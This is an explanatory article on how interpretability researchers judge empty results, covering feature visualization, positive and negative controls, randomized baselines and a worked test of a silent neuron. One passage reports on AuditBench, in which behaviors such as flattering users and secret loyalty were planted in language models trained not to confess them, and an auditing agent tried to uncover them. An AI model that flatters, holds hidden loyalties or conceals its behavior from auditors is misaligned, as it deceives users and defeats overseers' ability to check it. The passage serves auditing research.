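ResNet50 assigned only 21% of the older search's pictures to the right class, which is odd because that search maximizes the class output. Linse and colleagues' ResNet18 recognized almost all of their pictures. A high activation doesn't guarantee the right class, because the same image can activate another class even more, as Nguyen and colleagues note for two kinds of antelope. The settings may also have lowered the score, because Görgün and colleagues optimized these pictures through random crops, typically about a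 quarter of the image in size, and then tested the whole image.

Their results for 90 inner units of ResNet50 raise the same question. When a picture from the older search is compared with one of the 50 photographs that activate the unit most, the picture gives the higher activation only 31% of the time, compared with 56% for VITAL. Yet Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than natural images do. A search meant to maximize an activation should at least exceed what the best photographs achieve, so this version of the older search was probably a weak baseline. The same comparison is an easy test for any visualization that comes out blank or as noise, because the search has failed if some photograph activates the unit more.

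People also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand. In one study, 42 participants used visualizations to judge how changes to an image would affect a unit. For inner units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL and 87% with the older search. So even pictures that look like meaningless repetition can help people predict what a unit does.

### When VITAL fails

VITAL still produces poor pictures for some classes. In ResNet50, people had trouble with complex scenes such as the vacuum cleaner and the ambulance, and the Persian cat had an unrealistic structure. Görgün and colleagues attribute such distortions to the matching, which preserves how often each value occurs but loses local detail. In ViT-L-32, the scorpion and the water snake weren't clearly visible. This doesn't show that the network has no representation of scorpions, and its accuracy on photographs of them would be better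 evidence. The researchers suggest studying more closely which transformer blocks and constraints to use.

VITAL's results also depend heavily on the reference images. When the researchers added 20 images from other classes to the references, CLIP recognized only 47% of ResNet50's pictures instead of 67%. ResNet50 itself still assigned 99.9% to the intended class, so checking a network's own classifications can't reveal bad references. A silent unit has zero activation on every photograph, so the choice of references would be arbitrary. VITAL can therefore improve noisy pictures of active units but can't show whether a silent unit is dead.

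Activation maximization can be used on vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply the same procedure to the inner layers of both, and also use it to generate adversarial examples.

### Showing the most activating photographs

Instead of generating an image, a researcher can search a dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most. These photographs are never noise, and they show inputs the network could really receive. But Nguyen and colleagues list several drawbacks. The dataset may not contain the images that would activate the unit. A photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't reveal whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The top nine photographs may also show only one of several things the unit responds to.

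In vision transformers, a whole photograph can fail to show what a unit responds to, even when the response is simple. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features in early layers often fire on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so it shows the most activating patches instead of whole images.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that generating images takes less computation than testing each unit on many photographs. Whether it does depends on the number of units, because one pass over a dataset records every unit at once. VITAL takes two to three minutes for each inner unit, or about 85 hours for the 2,048 channels in ResNet50's last block if they run one at a time.

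Generated images and photographs that activate a unit work best together. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose generated image seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images and required them to differ, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur. The photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a color and texture much like dog fur.

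Using several images also helps when a unit responds to unrelated things, because a single image may blend them into something unrecognizable. For example, one ResNet50 channel responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies. Görgün and colleagues separated the two by grouping the image patches that activated the channel most and generating an image for each group.

When a search is run several times, the image with the highest activation may not be the clearest. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts activity in the human brain. For a brain region known to respond to faces, repeated searches all produced something face-like, but the clearest face wasn't the one with the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing by eye among several runs. This makes the pictures easier to read, but a researcher who expects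 a face may pick the run that happens to look like one.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) checks such a choice by constructing new inputs that contain the supposed concept and measuring whether they activate the unit. For the fur unit, these might be pictures of fur without a dog and of a dog without visible fur.

Checking which photographs most activate a unit helps explain why its visualization is blank. If some photographs activate the unit, it works and the search failed, so a different starting image or one of the gradient repairs should help. If no photograph activates it but a generated image produces a positive output in the unmodified network, the unit can fire, though perhaps only on images unlike any it would normally receive. If neither photographs nor generated images activate it, the unit may be dead, or the search may have stopped at a local maximum. Repeating the search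 from many different starting images makes the second explanation less likely.

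## How can one tell a failed tool from a fact about the network?

If an image search keeps failing from new starting points, the search itself is less likely to be at fault. How much less likely depends on how often such searches succeed when there is something to find. The same is true of every tool, and researchers can measure that success rate.

### The strength of one empty result

Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to contain or lack a certain kind of component. In earlier tests, the tool found 60% of the components that researchers had planted, and it returned nothing 95% of the time when there was nothing to find. At those rates, out of 200 such networks, 100 contain the component and the tool misses it in 40 of them. The other 100 lack it, and the tool returns nothing for 95. Of the 135 empty results, 40 are wrong, so after one empty result there is still about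 a 30% chance that the network contains the component.

In general, Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × P(empty | something there) / P(empty | nothing there)

The ratio here is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. A positive result from the same tool has a ratio of 0.60/0.05 = 12, which raises an even chance to 92%, so this tool's findings are much stronger evidence than its failures. The next table starts from even odds each time:

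| Planted components found | Empty when nothing is there | Chance that something is there after one empty result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 95% | 30% |
| 8% | 95% | 49% |
| 60% | 70% | 36% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% |

The starting odds matter too. If the researcher was 90% sure that the component exists, the 30% in the second row becomes 79%.

A second empty result from an equally good tool lowers the 30% to 15%, but only if the two tools miss different things. If both rely on gradients and the gradient is zero, the second result adds no evidence.

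The two rates in the formula come from two kinds of test. In a positive control, the researcher applies the tool to a case where they know there is something to find, and in a negative control, to a case where there is nothing to find.

### Networks with a known mechanism

A program called Tracr turns a short algorithm into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which parts carry out each step. But most of the weights and activations in such a transformer are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a trained network.

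Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known algorithms. During training, they replaced the activation of one part of the transformer with its value on another input, made the same replacement in the algorithm, and penalized any difference between the two outputs. They also replaced the activations of parts that should play no role, and penalized any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those parts can end up contributing to the answer.

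They ran five circuit-finding tools on 16 of these models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than plain attribution patching. Looking for the reason, the researchers found that the models' gradients were very small. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. The positive control therefore revealed a tool failure and helped identify its cause.

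*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a similar model that names the recipient in a sentence about two people. The first result column shows how often a random connection in the known circuit scores higher than a random one outside it; guessing would give 0.5. The second shows how far the behavior of circuits found in GPT-2 small deviates from the full model's, with 0 being best.

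| Method | Known circuit | Deviation in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but worse than guessing on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests it may have done poorly there because it is so slow that it ran on fewer examples, or because it tests each connection separately, which can miss joint effects. Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so results from this single model are noisy. Even so, a low score from exact patching would not justify ruling out a connection in this model.

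Results on natural networks are also incomplete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on the same naming task, different methods and metrics found different subsets of the attention heads in the published circuit, and no combination found them all.

The InterpBench models are tiny, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on them won't be reliable on large models, but a tool that succeeds on them may still be unreliable on large models. The known circuits may not be perfectly accurate, because setting parts outside them to zero sometimes changed the output. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends the collection to test whether AI agents can explain what each part does, which is harder than finding it.

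### Planted features and behaviors

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders by planting features instead of circuits. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, a top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

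If such an autoencoder finds 8% of features, the third row of the table above applies, and failing to find a feature for a concept is practically no evidence that the network lacks it. The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features, so a detection rate measured on common features would be far too optimistic for a rare one. The planted features were independent of one another, unlike those in SynthSAEBench, and features in real networks may be harder or easier to recover.

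In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviors, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. When it could only converse with the model, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generates many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%, while sparse autoencoders helped little.

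The success rate also depended on how the behavior had been planted. With the best tool, the rate was 87% for a group of models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared for models trained on example conversations and then trained more strongly not to confess. The agent always makes ten guesses, so these rates don't show how often it would correctly report that a model has no hidden behavior.

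A model used as a positive control may not reliably show the behavior planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed the behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in the other six, the reason may be that the behavior was planted too weakly.

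### Saliency maps from randomized networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known negative control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared saliency maps before and after replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't be showing what the network has learned.

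Plain gradients changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers.

The outline survives because integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the pixel values. For the same reason, gradient times input gives a black background a score of zero whatever the network has learned, so a blank background doesn't show whether the network uses it.

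Later work qualified the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input so that most of the original structure disappeared when the weights were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomized. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since a method that produced different noise for every network would pass.

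### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models, the models before training, and copies with randomized weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers tested how well each description predicted where the feature fires.

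In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random transformer still preserves information about which token it received, so its features can be easy to describe without reflecting anything learned. The average score doesn't show that features from random models mostly fired on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

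Other results do show a difference between trained and random networks. In the model with 70 million parameters, the random versions scored clearly lower. Heap and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Some methods find few or no features in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions. With random weights, none of the 175 tested features passed the threshold in two models, and 11 passed in a third.

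Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. In their most successful control, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This control scored about the same as a fully trained autoencoder on how well descriptions predicted when features fired (0.87 versus 0.90), on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 versus 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72).

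This control is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a learned component of 0.6, while two random directions in that layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the explained variance of one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another design became worse at editing facts. Concept detection still worked about as well, so it is a poor test of whether the features were learned. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a control that did markedly worse than trained dictionaries at controlling the name task through a few features. The researchers see their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

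A random dictionary can also help interpret an empty result. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained autoencoder to compare models before and after further training. It found a clear change after training on example answers, but none beyond the normal variation between runs after reinforcement learning. A single random dictionary, the only one tried, gave the same two results. The empty result is therefore not peculiar to the trained dictionary, and the change after training on example answers is not evidence about the learned features.

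### Dead salmon and random baselines

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without a correction for the huge number of comparisons, found brain activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar tests, and proposes applying the whole analysis to many randomized networks. If B is their number, then

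p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, p can't be lower than 0.048, and with 100 it can't be lower than 0.0099.

The paper tests probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomized versions. The other layers may still carry the information, since the tokens themselves carry much of it and random layers preserve it. The test shows only that the probes found no clear contribution from training there. That is also an empty result, and for sentiment, a larger set of reviews might have revealed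 a contribution.

A researcher can choose what to randomize based on the claim being tested. Reinitializing one block tests whether that block matters, and shuffling the labels tests whether a probe is just fitting noise. Rotating the activations keeps their information but mixes the units, so it tests whether individual units are special.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared a circuit of six attention heads, in a model that classifies particle collisions, with a baseline of 200 random sets of six heads from the same model. The circuit scored 0.953, and 8 of the random sets scored at least as high (p = 9/201, or about 4.5%). Because several other sets do at least as well, a head's absence from the circuit is weak evidence that it does nothing.

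If a tool reports false findings in random networks, its empty results are also weaker evidence. If the tool in the first example returned nothing in only 40% of cases without a component, it would return nothing equally often with and without one, as in the last row of the table. Its empty results would then depend on something else, such as which words are common in the data. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes a method of this kind. It inferred properties of words almost as readily from random or corrupted features, so a failure to find a property would be hard to interpret.

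### Testing one silent unit

Suppose a ReLU unit in a small language model outputs zero on a million tokens of encyclopedia text. Its block receives normalized vectors of 400 numbers, each with a Euclidean length of 20. The unit has a weight vector of length 1 and a bias of −6.

The researcher can start with a positive control on the recording script. If the weighted sums are centered on zero, raising the bias to 0 should make the unit fire on about half the tokens. If the recording still contains only zeros, the script is broken. The researcher then restores the bias and runs the following tests, roughly in order of increasing effort.

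The researcher adds 10 million tokens of computer code, conversations, chess games and other languages, including the first tokens of each passage. If the unit fires on chess games, the first result came from a gap in the dataset. If it fires only on opening tokens that the first script had skipped, the tool failed. If it never fires, the 3/N bound puts its firing rate below about 1 in 3.7 million, assuming the tokens are drawn independently from this mixture.

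Resampling the old text is no substitute for new text when a unit is silent, because every resample gives zeros. This limits the method in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), which uses resampling to measure how stable a neuron's explanation is. Counting how often the relevant content occurs also helps. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), 191 features were untestable for lack of data, and for 141 of them the concept never occurred in the test text.

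The value before the nonlinearity can show whether a unit that never fired still responds to its input. If the totals entering the ReLU average −6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest is −0.8, the unit responds but stays below the threshold of zero. If the totals follow a normal distribution, it fires about once in a billion tokens, and more often if extreme values are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Firing would be much less likely if every total were between −6.1 and −5.9. The weights allow a total of up to 20 − 6 = 14, so they don't rule out firing.

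The gradient through the ReLU is zero, but the researcher can still test the unit by setting its output to 2 and measuring how the model's predictions change. Almost any disturbance changes them a little, so the researcher should compare this effect with that of adding a random vector of the same length at the same place. If the unit's effect is clearly larger, later layers respond to its output, and the unit would matter if it fired. Otherwise, it probably wouldn't matter much even when active, at least at this strength and on this text.

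A researcher can search for text that raises the unit's total input, starting from different passages and random seeds. One text that makes the unit fire in the unmodified network proves that it can. If 20 searches all end below zero, that is better evidence that it can't than one failure, but all 20 may share a flaw because they use the same search method. Changing the settings can also matter a great deal. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits for a task about years. The circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better result on the usual score in 4% of pairs when removed signals were replaced with values from other prompts, and in 53% when they were replaced with zeros.

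Trying a method with different assumptions can help tell the two apart. For example, the researcher can average the vectors entering the block over chess text, subtract the overall average, and compare the result with the unit's weight vector. If the two vectors point in similar directions, more chess text is worth trying. This comparison requires neither a gradient nor an input that already activates the unit. Disagreement between methods is normal, however. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

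**Intervening on several components at once can reveal a backup.** A unit that seems dead may fire only when another component fails. To test this, the researcher can remove earlier attention heads, singly and in groups, and check whether the unit fires. If it does, and its output restores part of the lost answer, it isn't dead. If removing random heads also makes it fire, and its output restores nothing, it is probably reacting to unusual activations.

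A search can come up empty because it tests only groups that are too small. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the information for the name task. In GPT-2 small, no single head or pair was enough, but a set of three was. In each of five models that differed only in their random seed, exactly one pair was enough. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, so the researchers first narrowed the search to its 14 most influential heads.

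Backups can also mislead a search for the smallest circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which components A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either one alone reproduces the behavior, so the search returns one and omits the other. If it returns A, setting A to 0 in the full network reveals the omission, because B keeps the output correct. The output would always be 0 if A were the whole mechanism.

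A researcher can test a suspected cause by changing it. The totals average −6, which is also the bias, so the low bias is the likely cause. With a bias of −2, the unit would fire on about 2% of tokens. If most of these are chess moves, the unit has learned something about chess, but its threshold is too high for it to fire on the text tested so far. If the tokens have nothing in common, the unit may have stopped firing before it learned anything. The researcher should repeat the test with a few random weight vectors, because their top tokens can also seem to share a theme.

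This shows what keeps the unit inactive now, but not how it became inactive. To test whether large training steps made it inactive, the researcher would have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, which is usually the test that requires the most compute.

Some of the clearest answers about empty results have come from correcting a suspected cause and checking whether the result changes. In one case, subtracting the mean revived dead features. In another, Geng and colleagues suspected that circuits were ranked wrongly because removing the rest of the network changes the inputs to the parts that remain. When they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 wrong rankings reversed. They had selected these cases for the test, so the figure doesn't show how common this cause is.

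### When the tests disagree

Some disagreements disappear once the researcher states the claim precisely. For example, a constructed vector may activate a unit that no text activates, so the unit can fire but may never do so in use. Similarly, forcing a silent unit to fire may change the network's predictions even though removing it does not.

Forcing a feature on and removing it can also give conflicting results for active features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested 405 features both ways. Removing the feature supported its supposed role in 183 cases, and forcing it on did so in 100 of the other 222. A researcher who had only removed features would have counted those 100 as failures. As a positive control, the paper also removed a direction chosen for its influence on the concept's word. In some models this often harmed other predictions more than the intended one,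 so the paper used the control only in models where that happened in fewer than 10% of cases.

When two tests of the same claim disagree, the one that does better on known cases deserves more weight. Suppose a silent unit's totals come close to zero, which suggests that it can fire, but the text search finds nothing that activates it. The researcher can run the same search on units that fire about once in 10 million tokens, withholding the text known to activate them. If the search finds activating text for 60% of these units, its failure on the silent unit is only modest evidence that the unit doesn't respond to text at all. If it finds text for 95%, the evidence is much stronger, though a unit that fires once in a billion tokens may be harder to activate than those in the control. Kramár and colleagues' limit on missed components is useful in a similar way, because it shows how large an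 effect the tool could still have overlooked.
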